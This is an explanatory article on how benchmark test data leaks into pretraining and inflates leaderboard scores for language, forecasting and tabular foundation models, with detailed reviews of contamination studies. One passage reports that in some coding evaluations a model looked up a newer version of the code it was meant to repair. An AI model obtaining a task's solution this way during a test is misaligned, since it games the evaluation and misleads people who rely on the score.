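# Benchmark data in pretraining: how it inflates machine-learning leaderboards and why the extent is hard to estimate

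## Leaderboards, test sets and pretraining

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known for language models, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. Developers quote these scores when they announce a model, and customers use them to choose between models.

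Both groups read the score as a sign of how the model will do on questions outside the benchmark. This is reliable only if the training data excludes the test set, the examples evaluators use to score the model. Many current models learn first from very large collections of public data, which often include test sets. A high score may therefore come partly from exposure to the test, and for most models nobody outside the developer can tell how much.

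### Why test examples stay out of training

A user of a model wants to know its generalisation error, which is its average error on future examples. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, defines this as the expected value of L(y, f(x)). Here x is an input, y the correct answer, f(x) the model's output and L a measure of how wrong the output is. Nobody can compute this expectation, because nobody has all the future examples. A test set of M examples gives an estimate:

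$$\text{average test error} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(y_m, f(x_m)\big)$$

If the M examples come from the same distribution as the future ones, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low on a particular test set but is right on average. A poll of randomly chosen voters estimates an election result in the same way.

The argument also requires that the model was chosen without using the sample. Training adjusts f until the error on the training examples is small. If the test examples were among them, training has reduced the same errors that are being averaged, and the average no longer indicates how f will do on other examples. In an extreme case, a program that stores every training example with its answer and guesses at random on everything else makes no errors on the stored examples but does no better than chance on new ones. The Edinburgh notes give a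 more ordinary case, fitting both a sloping line and a constant to the same data. The line can never do worse on those data, even if they are random noise, because a constant is a line with zero slope. Scores on training data therefore favour the more flexible model whether or not its flexibility improves predictions on new data.

Choosing between models can also bias the estimate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, points out that if a researcher tries many models on one test set and keeps the best, the winner's test error will understate its true error, sometimes substantially. The damage was slight in practice, although for years this had looked like the main danger because thousands of papers relied on the same few test sets. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor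 in GenAI Evaluation*, describe their surprise at studies of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When researchers collected new test images, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

### Who chooses the training data

Benchmark designers used to fix the training set as well as the test set. *ML scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes the strict version of this arrangement, the Common Task Framework. Competitors each derive a prediction rule from a public training dataset, and a referee runs the rules on test data that the competitors cannot see.

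Most academic benchmarks were less strict. The designer published one training set and one test set, and each researcher trained a new model from scratch on the training set and scored it on the test set, so results were directly comparable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt remarks that practitioners put test sets on the internet even though statistical theory called for locking them in a vault. Publishing the test set did little harm as long as everyone trained only on the designated training set.

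Pretraining removed that safeguard. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns from broad data before it is adapted to particular tasks. For a language model, the data are mostly text from the web. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that different parties now choose the test sets and the training sets. Evaluation designers often release their test sets, but model developers often do not release their training sets. They examined 30 developers' flagship language models, all with results published before September 2024, and found that nine had either open training data or adequate published information on the overlap between training and test data.

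Test examples can enter training data unintentionally. A crawler may copy them from GitHub or Hugging Face, which host code and datasets. The training data may also include the material a test was made from, such as the Wikipedia articles used for SQuAD, a reading test. A company may store the questions that evaluators send to its model and train a later model on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists as sources blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions, which keep the structure of a problem but change its wording.

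Developers assemble different pretraining collections, so their models differ in what they have been exposed to. Exposure can therefore raise some models' scores more than others and change their order on the leaderboard. Hardt compares this to an exam in which the weaker student has prepared better for the questions that come up.

### Foundation models for text, tables and time series

Developers pretrain a foundation model on broad data and then apply it to many tasks or datasets. Language models are the most familiar kind, but there are now also foundation models for tables and for forecasting, and the test items are quite different in each.

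A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next piece of a text. After this stage, and before any training to follow instructions, it is called a base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reprints one test item, problem 66 of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The model has to write a function that adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For the input "abAB", the function should return 131, because the code for A is 65 and the code for B is 66. The evaluator runs the function on several inputs and checks the results.

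A tabular foundation model learns from many tables, real or artificially generated, to predict one column from others. It then receives a new table with the answer column filled in for some rows and predicts the missing answers, usually without further training. A test item might be one row of a bank's customer records, where the model uses age, occupation and account balance to predict whether the customer opened a savings deposit. Many benchmark tables come from public repositories such as OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

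A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as daily sales or hourly temperatures. A time series foundation model, such as Amazon's Chronos, trains on many series from many fields and then forecasts series it was not trained on. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) built a test for Chronos. Each item consists of 512 days of rainfall at one American gauge, and the model has to forecast the next 64 days.

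Evaluators often test pretrained forecasting models zero-shot, meaning on a dataset the model is supposed never to have trained on. Yang and colleagues note that benchmark data is then the only way to judge a model, since nobody fits it to the series in question. But the pretraining collections and the benchmarks come from the same public archives, so the model may have already trained on the test data.

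### Contamination and inflation

Contamination is the presence in training data of test examples or equivalent material. A search of the training files can establish it, if the files are available. Inflation is the part of a score that the model would not have achieved without contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) expresses it as the amount by which the contaminated model outscores a clean one, whose training data held nothing that contaminates the test. Measuring this difference requires a clean model, which in most cases nobody has trained.

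Researchers disagree about what training material should count as equivalent to test data. The clear case is an exact duplicate, a training item that contains a test example word for word apart from formatting. Most definitions also cover semantic duplicates, such as paraphrases and translations, which are worded differently but teach the solution. *When Benchmarks Leak* also includes any data from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly divided benchmark. This broadens the definition considerably, because under the older arrangement the training set was this kind of data and everyone was expected to use it. Sculley and colleagues defend a strict standard on other grounds. They argue that people want generative models to handle unfamiliar tasks, so a test item too similar to anything in training measures the wrong thing, even if it is not a copy.

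A test item can be in the training data and have no effect on the score. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or it might have been trained on the item only once, among billions of others, and retained nothing usable. Yang and colleagues examined a case of this kind in November 2026. They took 299 stretches of rainfall data from 2010 to 2014 and confirmed, day by day, that the same values were in the released training files of Chronos. They compared these with 300 stretches from the same years, recorded at gauges in the same national network whose records were not in the files. All four versions of Chronos that they tested produced slightly worse forecasts for the first group than for the second, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

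Part of the gap arose because rainfall in the first group was harder to predict. After correcting for this, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage was at most about 5% of the model's error measure. They also estimated that each day of these records appeared in only about one training excerpt, and that a whole test item almost never did. The study therefore found contamination but no detectable inflation. A small effect remains possible, and the result covers only one family of models and one kind of measurement. The comparison gauges had also recorded many of the same storms, so the study could measure the benefit of training on a gauge's own record, but not the benefit of exposure to the weather of those years.

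Some researchers define contamination by its effect instead. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define it as artificially high benchmark performance that does not carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. By that definition, the rainfall data would count as contamination only if they had raised the score. The usual definition is still the presence of benchmark data in the training data, which lets researchers establish the cause separately from the effect.

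### Tuning towards a benchmark

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on any test items. The developer may include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because the important benchmarks use that format, or may choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases in which the test examples themselves enter training. It classes training on data from the same distribution as the test as benchmaxxing, whereas *When Benchmarks Leak* would call such data contamination.

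The effect can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same task-relevant material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

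Memorised test questions could have produced the original gap. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which the newer models had no advantage. On these benchmarks, the model's answer is usually the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and had the model pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models outperformed the older ones. The questions were the same in both versions, so familiarity with the format is a better explanation than recall of the questions. The evidence is indirect, because the pretraining data of most recent models are not public, and it does not rule out some contamination as well.

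Opinions differ on whether such tuning is a fault. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and object only to comparing models that have had different amounts of it. Extra training on multiple-choice questions makes a model better at answering them, including ones not in its training data, but the higher score does not establish greater knowledge of law or medicine.

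### Looking up answers during the test

Contamination and tuning both happen before the test begins, but a model with web access can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search-based systems from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the systems retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face with the correct answers attached. Accuracy was higher on those questions, but they might just have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, averaged over the benchmarks in the study. The effect on the overall score is small, but Han and colleagues note that a single percentage point can change the ranking on this benchmark.

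Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of exposure. A search may return only addresses that belong to the benchmark, a page with the question or its source passage, or a page with both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, one system's searches returned the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The highest estimate of the gain in score from exposure was 4%, on a small subset of Humanity's Last Exam, assuming that questions with and without leaked material were equally difficult.

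NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases in which a model gains access to a task's solution during an evaluation. In some coding tests, for example, the model looked up a more recent version of the code it was supposed to repair. Solution contamination is easier to deal with than test examples in pretraining data, which remain a problem even when the model is disconnected from the internet. The searches appear in the system's logs, and an evaluator can block a website or disconnect the model and run the test again.

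## How forecasting datasets end up in both training and test sets

A forecasting model receives the recent history of a series and returns a prediction of the values that follow. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, the paper behind a prominent forecasting benchmark of the same name, write the prediction as a probability distribution:

$$p\left(Y_{t:t+h} \mid Y_{t-l:t},\; Z_{t-l:t+h}\right)$$

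Y is the series, t is the time of the forecast, l is the number of past values the model receives, and h, the horizon, is the number of future values it has to predict. Z is any additional information, such as a calendar of public holidays, and many tasks have none. Because the output is a distribution, the model can give a middle estimate for each future day and a range that probably contains the true value.

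Older statistical methods estimate this distribution from the series itself. ARIMA, a standard example, predicts each value from a weighted combination of recent values and recent errors, and the forecaster estimates the weights anew for every series. A pretrained model already has its weights, so a shop can enter its past sales and get a forecast without fitting anything. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) accepts that organisations no longer have to build and maintain a model for every series, but he does not think anyone has yet demonstrated a general gain in accuracy.

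Developers call such forecasts zero-shot. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) notes that the teams behind Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and TabPFN reported predicted distributions more than 35% more accurate than those of methods such as ARIMA.

Forecasters used to prevent contamination by splitting each series at a date, fitting the model to the earlier part and scoring it on the later part. This is enough for a model that learns from one series. A pretrained model learns from many, so its developers usually hold back whole datasets for testing instead. Comparisons between models are then fair only if every developer held back the same datasets. Most users cannot check whether a test series was in the pretraining data, although any user can confirm that nobody fitted the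 model to that series after pretraining.

### Tracing 401 datasets through 22 models

They have not done so. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 forecasting models published at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. This meant reading each paper and its appendix, and sometimes the source code. They identified 401 datasets and recorded how each model's developers had used them:

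- Pretraining: the developers used the dataset only for the initial training.
- Train/test: they split the dataset at a date, fine-tuned on the earlier part and tested on the later part.
- Zero-shot: they kept the dataset entirely for testing.

Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Only those datasets allow, in principle, a zero-shot comparison of all 22 models. Each new model trained on a different mix of data can reduce the number further.

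The 6% describes the 22 models as a group, so it does not mean that a typical model has trained on 94% of its test data. Two models can be fairly compared on a dataset that only a third model used for pretraining. A dataset also counts as used if a developer trained only on its earlier years and excluded the test period. On the other hand, the tracing may miss some uses, because it depends on what developers disclosed and on recognising datasets that appear under other names.

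Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on Australian Electricity Demand, a dataset in the public Monash archive. Moirai was trained on one period of the same dataset and tested on another, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. A table that ranked all five models on this dataset would compare models that had trained on at least part of it with models that had not. Many researchers also treat the Informer collection as a zero-shot benchmark, although Lag-Llama's pretraining data include some of its series.

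Overlap can also occur within a single paper. Meyer and colleagues noticed that an hourly traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's pretraining data and the benchmark results that the model's developers reported. They call this a potential overlap and do not estimate its effect.

### The same data under different names

Comparing the names of training and test datasets misses a good deal of overlap, because people who assemble collections often rename, rescale or resample what they copy. A dataset of electricity use first published as ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014 is called "Electricity" in the Monash archive and "ECL" in the Informer collection. Another Monash dataset, Elecdemand, contains part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. The pretraining data list that accompanies GIFT-Eval includes the two as separate entries.

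Names can also suggest an overlap that does not exist. Two collections contain a ride-share dataset for 2015, and both cite the same source on GitHub. Meyer and colleagues examined the contents and found Uber journeys in one and Lyft journeys in the other.

Solar power data has a more complicated history. All the versions in the table below originally come from one American provider, but they cover different areas and have different intervals between measurements.

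| Collection | Area | Interval | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos training data | All US states | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining |
| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining for Lag-Llama and Tiny Time Mixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing |

GIFT-Eval took the Alabama solar data from a third repository, LSTNet, rather than from the provider or Monash. The later TiRex and Toto teams noticed the overlap and left the solar data out of training as a precaution, although the TiRex team remarked that it was hard to confirm that the versions were the same. Sundial states that all overlaps with GIFT-Eval were removed but does not list them, so a reader cannot tell whether the solar data was removed.

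A reliable check therefore has to compare the values, but a search for identical numbers will miss rescaled copies. Suppose a training file contains the half-hourly readings 5,120, 5,046 and 4,987, and a test file gives the same readings in thousands, as 5.120, 5.046 and 4.987. No number occurs in both files, yet the correlation between the two series is 1. Resampled copies are harder to detect. An hourly figure combines twelve five-minute readings, so it may not appear anywhere in the five-minute data. The person checking has to guess that someone aggregated the data, repeat the aggregation and line up the dates.

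In their rainfall study, Yang and colleagues had to convert units to compare the weather archive, which recorded rain in tenths of a millimetre, with Chronos's training files, which used hundredths of an inch. The values matched day by day only after conversion. The researchers could not repeat the check for the UCI repository's electricity data because they could not reproduce the version in Chronos's files from the original. This kind of comparison is impossible when developers do not release their training files, so researchers have to rely on indirect methods such as the one in *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

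Even when the origin of the data is clear, developers disagree about whether a resampled copy counts as overlap. Some treat the hourly and daily versions of a dataset as independent, while others design their models to recognise the same pattern at different intervals, which assumes that the versions are related. Meyer and colleagues argue that they should count as related because they correlate very highly once the dates are aligned, and because a capable model should recognise the same trend at either resolution. This is convincing for a daily series computed from an hourly one. How much a model gains from such overlap in practice is unknown, since both experiments they describe used series with the same interval.

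### Leakage through related series

Forecasters usually call contamination "leakage". The cases described so far are direct leakage, in which the training data contains some version of the test series. Leakage can also be indirect, which requires only that the training data contain a related series from the same period as the test series.

Meyer and colleagues use two stock indices to illustrate how test information can leak through a related series. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on Germany's DAX index, including the months of the 2020 crash, but leaves out the American S&P 500. The pandemic caused both indices to fall sharply at about the same time and then recover. An evaluator gives the model the S&P 500 up to the start of the crash and asks it to forecast the following months. This history closely resembles that of the DAX, and the model has trained on what the DAX did next, so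 it can reproduce the fall and some of the recovery. A search for copies would find nothing, because the training data contains no S&P 500 values, yet the model has used later DAX values that no one forecasting before the crash could have had.

To test whether this happens, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) on two versions of a dataset. Each version contained 484 series, of which seven were stock indices from outside the test and the rest were unrelated to finance. Neither version included the S&P 500. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other, which added about 1,600 values from the test period to a total of roughly 205,000. The two versions were almost the same size, so the second model had no advantage in the amount of data.

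Meyer and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 190 index points for the models with overlapping stock data, about 12% lower than the 217 for those without. For the rest of the test period, the averages were nearly equal. This is consistent with the overlapping models having learned the shape of the crash. Meyer and colleagues call the result "unambiguous", which is too strong. The overlapping model did worse in two of the ten runs, and in the later period its performance in single runs ranged from 36% better to 61% worse than the other model's.

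A larger effect comes from an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), which Meyer and colleagues also report. It used passenger numbers for public transport in Madrid during 2024. The metro series was used only for testing. When the bus, road and train series in the training data stopped before the test period, the average error on the metro series was 439. When they continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the test series, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from training on more recent data.

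The same effect could occur in many places in popular collections. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all used Melbourne weather records from 2010 to 2021 and counts of pedestrians in Melbourne, which have a test period in April 2020. Rain and heat affect how many people walk, so the weather records might contain information about the pedestrian counts in the test period. Meyer and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility and did not measure it.

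They also expect large commercial models to be more susceptible than their small one, because such models can memorise more and train on more related series. Yang and colleagues found that susceptibility depends on the model. They took released models from four families and trained them further on rainfall data, to which they had added series closely related to certain test items. Some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends of the test item with another series. Two versions of TimesFM forecast the test items noticeably better after 20 exposures to the blends or 40 to the near-duplicates. Chronos showed no improvement on the main tests after 320 exposures, though a more sensitive measure found a trace of the blends. Because the added series were artificial, the experiment shows what a model can learn from series related to a test item but does not measure how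 much such series have inflated scores on real leaderboards.

### Whether this is cheating or legitimate transfer

Pretraining is supposed to let a model apply what it has learned from some series to others. For example, it might learn from one shop's records that sales rise before Christmas and use this to forecast another shop's sales. Anyone who objects to indirect leakage has to explain why learning from the DAX is different.

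The difference is what information is available when people use the model. A shop forecasting its sales for next December can use patterns from earlier Decembers, but not other shops' sales next December, because those have not happened yet. The model in the stock example draws on months that would still be in the future in any real use, so its advantage disappears after the test, even though no one intended to cheat. If the task were instead to reconstruct missing records from 2020, data from other markets in the same months would be a proper source.

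For this reason, Meyer and colleagues want every test period to begin after the training data of all the models being compared, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar rule. A later test period keeps models from having trained on the particular events being tested, but they may still be familiar with that type of data. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared pretrained models with older methods on observations from 2026, after every model had been released. The largest gain was on weekly page views of Wikipedia articles, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia page views also make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data.

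The general strength of pretrained models does not fully explain this. On the Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked on average about half a place above the Chronos models, compared with a tenth of a place elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so the difference cannot come from some series being easier. It could still come from TimesFM's design, which may suit series with sudden bursts for reasons unrelated to its training data.

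Moghadasi and Ghaderi regard such familiarity as a weaker form of contamination. Yang and colleagues consider it debatable whether this is leakage at all, since learning a domain is the purpose of pretraining. Their view seems right for a user forecasting Wikipedia traffic, because next year's page views will probably behave much like last year's and the advantage will last. The same score is a poor guide for a hospital forecasting admissions. A leaderboard that averages over many domains can therefore favour the model whose training data best matches the benchmark's mixture, even when no test value has leaked.

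### How much leakage has raised scores

Aksu and colleagues, who designed the GIFT-Eval benchmark, were unusually well placed to measure direct leakage. The released version of Moirai had been trained on data that overlapped with their benchmark, and Salesforce, where most of them worked, had published the pretraining code. They retrained Moirai on a collection without the overlap and compared the two versions.

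The next table gives some results for the largest of the three model sizes. Each figure is a percentage error divided by that of a simple forecast that repeats the previous season, for example the same hour of the previous day. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the model did no better than the simple forecast. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times as long as the short one.

| Test data | Horizon | Without overlap | With overlap |
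|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | Short | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| | Medium | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| | Long | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| M_DENSE urban transport, hourly | Short | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| | Medium | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| | Long | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| SZ_TAXI, every 15 minutes | Short | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| | Medium | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| | Long | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| M_DENSE urban transport, daily | Short | 0.63 | 0.67 |
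| Restaurant visitors, daily | Short | 0.76 | 0.75 |

On the Seattle data, overlap cut the medium-horizon error by more than half. On daily data, the score with overlap was about the same or slightly worse. Meyer and colleagues averaged the results for four combinations of dataset and interval. The version with overlap had a lower error by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long, where a point is one hundredth of the simple forecast's error. The reduction was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the middle one and 34 for the large one, and they conclude that larger models benefit more from leakage.

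The averages exaggerate the evidence for that conclusion, though it may be correct. They omit five of the nine combinations that Aksu and colleagues tested, including all the daily data. Much of the large model's gain comes from the hourly M_DENSE data, where the large version without overlap did worse than simple repetition while the smaller versions without overlap did better. Something may have gone wrong in training that large version. GIFT-Eval's published table also gives the same figures for hourly Seattle traffic at medium and long horizons as for hourly M_DENSE at short and medium ones, probably because of a copying error. Without the hourly M_DENSE results and the repeated figures, the large model's average gain drops from 34 points to about 16.

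It is also unclear exactly what leaked. GIFT-Eval reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing, and Aksu and colleagues describe the leak as coming from the training portions, but Meyer and colleagues write that the model was exposed to the test data. If only the earlier portions leaked, Moirai benefited from training on the history of the same sensors, which any method fitted to those series would also have used. The comparison would still be unfair to other zero-shot models, but it would not be evidence that Moirai had memorised the test values.

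Meyer and colleagues also collected published comparisons in which the overlap was accidental. FoundTS, a benchmark by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024), included three datasets on which some of the tested models had been pretrained. Meyer and colleagues calculated that those models' errors on the three datasets were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without the overlap, compared with an advantage of 0.3% to 14% on the other datasets. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so these figures presumably measure how far the other models' errors exceeded those of the exposed models. In that case, the exposed models' errors on the three datasets were about 32% to 65% lower.

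In another comparison, by Montet, Pasquier and Wolf (2025), Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9 on Spanish electricity data it had trained on, while the best non-foundation model had an error of 8.1. Saravanan, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) tested several models on an electricity dataset that all of them had used in pretraining. None of these comparisons includes a version of the exposed model pretrained without the test dataset, so the effect of leakage cannot be separated from the model's other strengths. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown a significant effect only in isolated cases.

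The main counter-evidence is the rainfall study by Yang and colleagues, which found no detectable advantage for Chronos. Chronos trained on each day of those records about once, whereas Moirai's published training schedule implies several passes over its data. Repetition might therefore explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues detected no memorisation even after training the small version of Moirai on exact copies of test items up to 320 times. That result is consistent with the modest gain for that version in GIFT-Eval. Nobody has run the same experiment on the large version.

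The choice of score also matters, because a leaderboard based on a standard measure of forecast error could easily fail to show a modest amount of inflation on the rainfall data. About 73% of the days in that data were dry, so Chronos's median forecast was zero for most days. One version of Chronos scored 0.6398 on the standard measure, the same to four decimal places as a forecast of no rain at all would have scored. Yang and colleagues therefore based their results on the model's training loss, which depended less on the rainfall itself than the other three measures they tried.

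### Pretraining without public data

Olivares and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, avoided the problem by pretraining on data that no public benchmark could contain. They used 1.58 billion retail demand series from the company's records, plus artificial series they generated from trends, seasonal waves and random processes. They then retrained several well-known forecasting networks on this collection and tested them on more than 100,000 series in 15 public datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism competitions.

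Two statistical methods, ARIMA and a simple combination of several classical models, had the lowest errors on 11 of the 15 datasets. Overall, the statistical methods beat the best foundation models by 8.2% on a measure of the whole predicted distribution and by 20% on a measure of single-value forecasts, excluding TimesFM because its developers had trained it on M4. The study gives strong reason to doubt the gains developers have reported, but leakage is only one possible reason for the difference. Olivares and colleagues also tuned the statistical methods more carefully than earlier papers had, and patterns in retail demand may not transfer well to the economic and tourism data in the competitions.

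In their results for individual models, TimesFM had errors 22% to 31% below those of ARIMA on M4's monthly, quarterly and yearly series. On the other competitions, its results ranged from 29% better than ARIMA to 30% worse. Training on M4 could explain this difference, although TimesFM might simply suit the M4 series.

The released version of Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos, was also trained on M4. Olivares and colleagues retrained the same design on their own collection, which excluded M4. The retrained version was more accurate than the released one on M4's daily, weekly and monthly series, and less accurate on the yearly series. The two training sets differ in more than M4, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect, but it does show that a model trained on a benchmark can be less accurate on it than a model that was not.

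## Overlap between training tables and test tables

Most developers of tabular foundation models generate their training tables by computer, which avoids the problem that shared archives cause in forecasting. Others train on real tables from OpenML, Kaggle or the web, where benchmark designers also find their test tables.

### Predicting a column from labelled rows

To predict which loan applicants will default, a tabular foundation model takes as input their applications and records of past loans with known outcomes. Developers call these past records the context. The model's parameters do not change after pretraining.

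Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe how TabPFN, the first model of this kind, learned to do this. Its developers drew a mechanism φ at random from a wide range of possibilities. One mechanism might make income affect debt, and both affect default, with some random noise. The developers used the mechanism to generate a table, hid part of the answer column and adjusted the model to predict the hidden answers better. They repeated this for millions of tables. For a new row x\* and context D, the ideal prediction of the missing answer y\* is

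$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi$$

This is an average over all the mechanisms, weighted toward those that best fit the completed rows. The trained model approximates this average in a single pass. The model's accuracy depends on whether the generated mechanisms resemble the process behind the real data, and real borrowers may behave quite differently.

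### Synthetic and real training tables

A model trained only on generated tables cannot have trained on a benchmark's real ones. Baesens and colleagues list seven models whose developers report training them this way, including TabPFNv2, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2.

Developers still have a reason to use real tables, which may contain patterns that the generators miss. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) took TabPFNv2, which had been trained on more than 100 million generated tables, and trained it further on 71 real ones. Its average score on 29 test tables rose from 0.954 to 0.976, on a scale where 1 is the best result on each table among the methods compared and 0 is the worst. Another model, TabDPT, was trained only on real tables, 123 of them from OpenML.

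Test data can influence even a model trained on generated tables, because developers can still choose its design by benchmark results. In *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), Prior Labs describes training about 100 models on generated tables, varying some 50 settings, and scoring them on its own validation tables. It then used TabPFNv2 to predict the scores of 10,000 other combinations of settings, and fully trained the promising ones. If validation tables like these include a public benchmark's tables, or closely resemble them, the selection favours designs that suit the benchmark. A few dozen settings can store far less about a particular table than a model's parameters can, so any resulting inflation is probably smaller than from training on the table itself.

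### Tabula-8B and its web tables

Tabula-8B is a language model that takes each row of a table as sentences such as "The age is 41." Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, 2024) made it by training Meta's Llama 3 8B further on T4, a collection of 4 million tables from the web and GitHub, using each table at most once.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might be in T4. They compared accuracy on those tables with accuracy on the rest and reported that contamination had not affected their overall findings. Accuracy was lower on the tables that might be in T4, but this was true of every method, including XGBoost, which learns only from rows of the table being tested and cannot benefit from T4. Those tables were therefore probably harder, and Tabula-8B may still have benefited from any it saw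 in training.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B on 165 Kaggle datasets in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*. They searched T4 for the datasets on which the model had scored highest and found some form of contamination in eight of the top ten. The table below gives four examples and other ways a model could have reached the answer.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy | What the search found in T4 | Another route to the answer |
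|---|---|---|---|
| US women's employment: was she in the labour force? | 99.6% | All 753 rows, with answers | Her hours of work are among the inputs |
| Bitcoin: which quarter of past prices does the closing price fall in? | 99.1% | Two example rows, with answers, in three and four files | The adjusted closing price is among the inputs |
| Pokémon: what is the character's main type? | 99.0% | All 98 rows that a comparison model got wrong, with answers | General knowledge of the characters |
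| Peloton: on what weekday was the workout? | 99.4% | No rows, but one of the dates with its weekday 844 times | Calendar arithmetic |

T4 contains every row of the employment data with the same values, although some column names differ slightly, such as "k618" for "kids618", and the answers are yes and no instead of 1 and 0. An accuracy of 99.6% on this dataset is therefore no evidence that the model can handle new tables, but it does not prove recall either. In the two rows that Gorla and Puduppully print, the woman who worked 1,640 hours was in the labour force and the woman who worked none was not, so a model could have answered from the hours column alone.

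None of the rows in the Peloton data are in T4, but a model could still have learned the weekday of at least one test date from unrelated tables there. The task is to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, together with the word "Tuesday", and found 844 records. Of these, 637 came from power-grid monitoring, and others came from bus timetables and transit delay reports.

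Removing duplicate rows cannot prevent this, because a duplicate search compares whole rows, and a record of grid frequency has almost nothing in common with a record of a workout. But the answer depends only on the date and weekday columns, and the same pair of values occurs in both records. To find this overlap, the person checking has to work out which facts would solve the task and search for them. Removing those facts would mean discarding every training table that lists dates with their weekdays.

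It is doubtful whether this should count as contamination. A model that has learned the weekday of a past date can use it in any table with that date, including a user's own, but this won't help with dates missing from the training data. The T4 tables may not have been necessary either. Gorla and Puduppully trained a comparison model from the same Llama 3 on general instructions and some examples in the quartile format of the Bitcoin task, but no T4 tables, and it scored 94.2% on the Peloton data.

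On 119 datasets with yes-or-no or category answers, Tabula-8B was on average 4.9 percentage points more accurate than a version of Llama 3 trained only on general instructions. Without five datasets that Gorla and Puduppully considered contaminated, the difference was still 4.1 points. Contamination may therefore explain some of the near-perfect scores but not most of the average advantage. However, the search for contamination covered only the top performers and may have missed other cases.

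The result was more striking for tasks where the model predicts which quarter of the range a number falls in. Tabula-8B led the comparison model trained on that format by 17.9 points on 12 datasets of share prices and other financial data, but the two were level on 14 other datasets. Gorla and Puduppully attribute the lead to contamination. But Tabula-8B could also have learned from the many price tables in T4 that closing and adjusted closing prices are usually similar, which would help with price tables it had never trained on.

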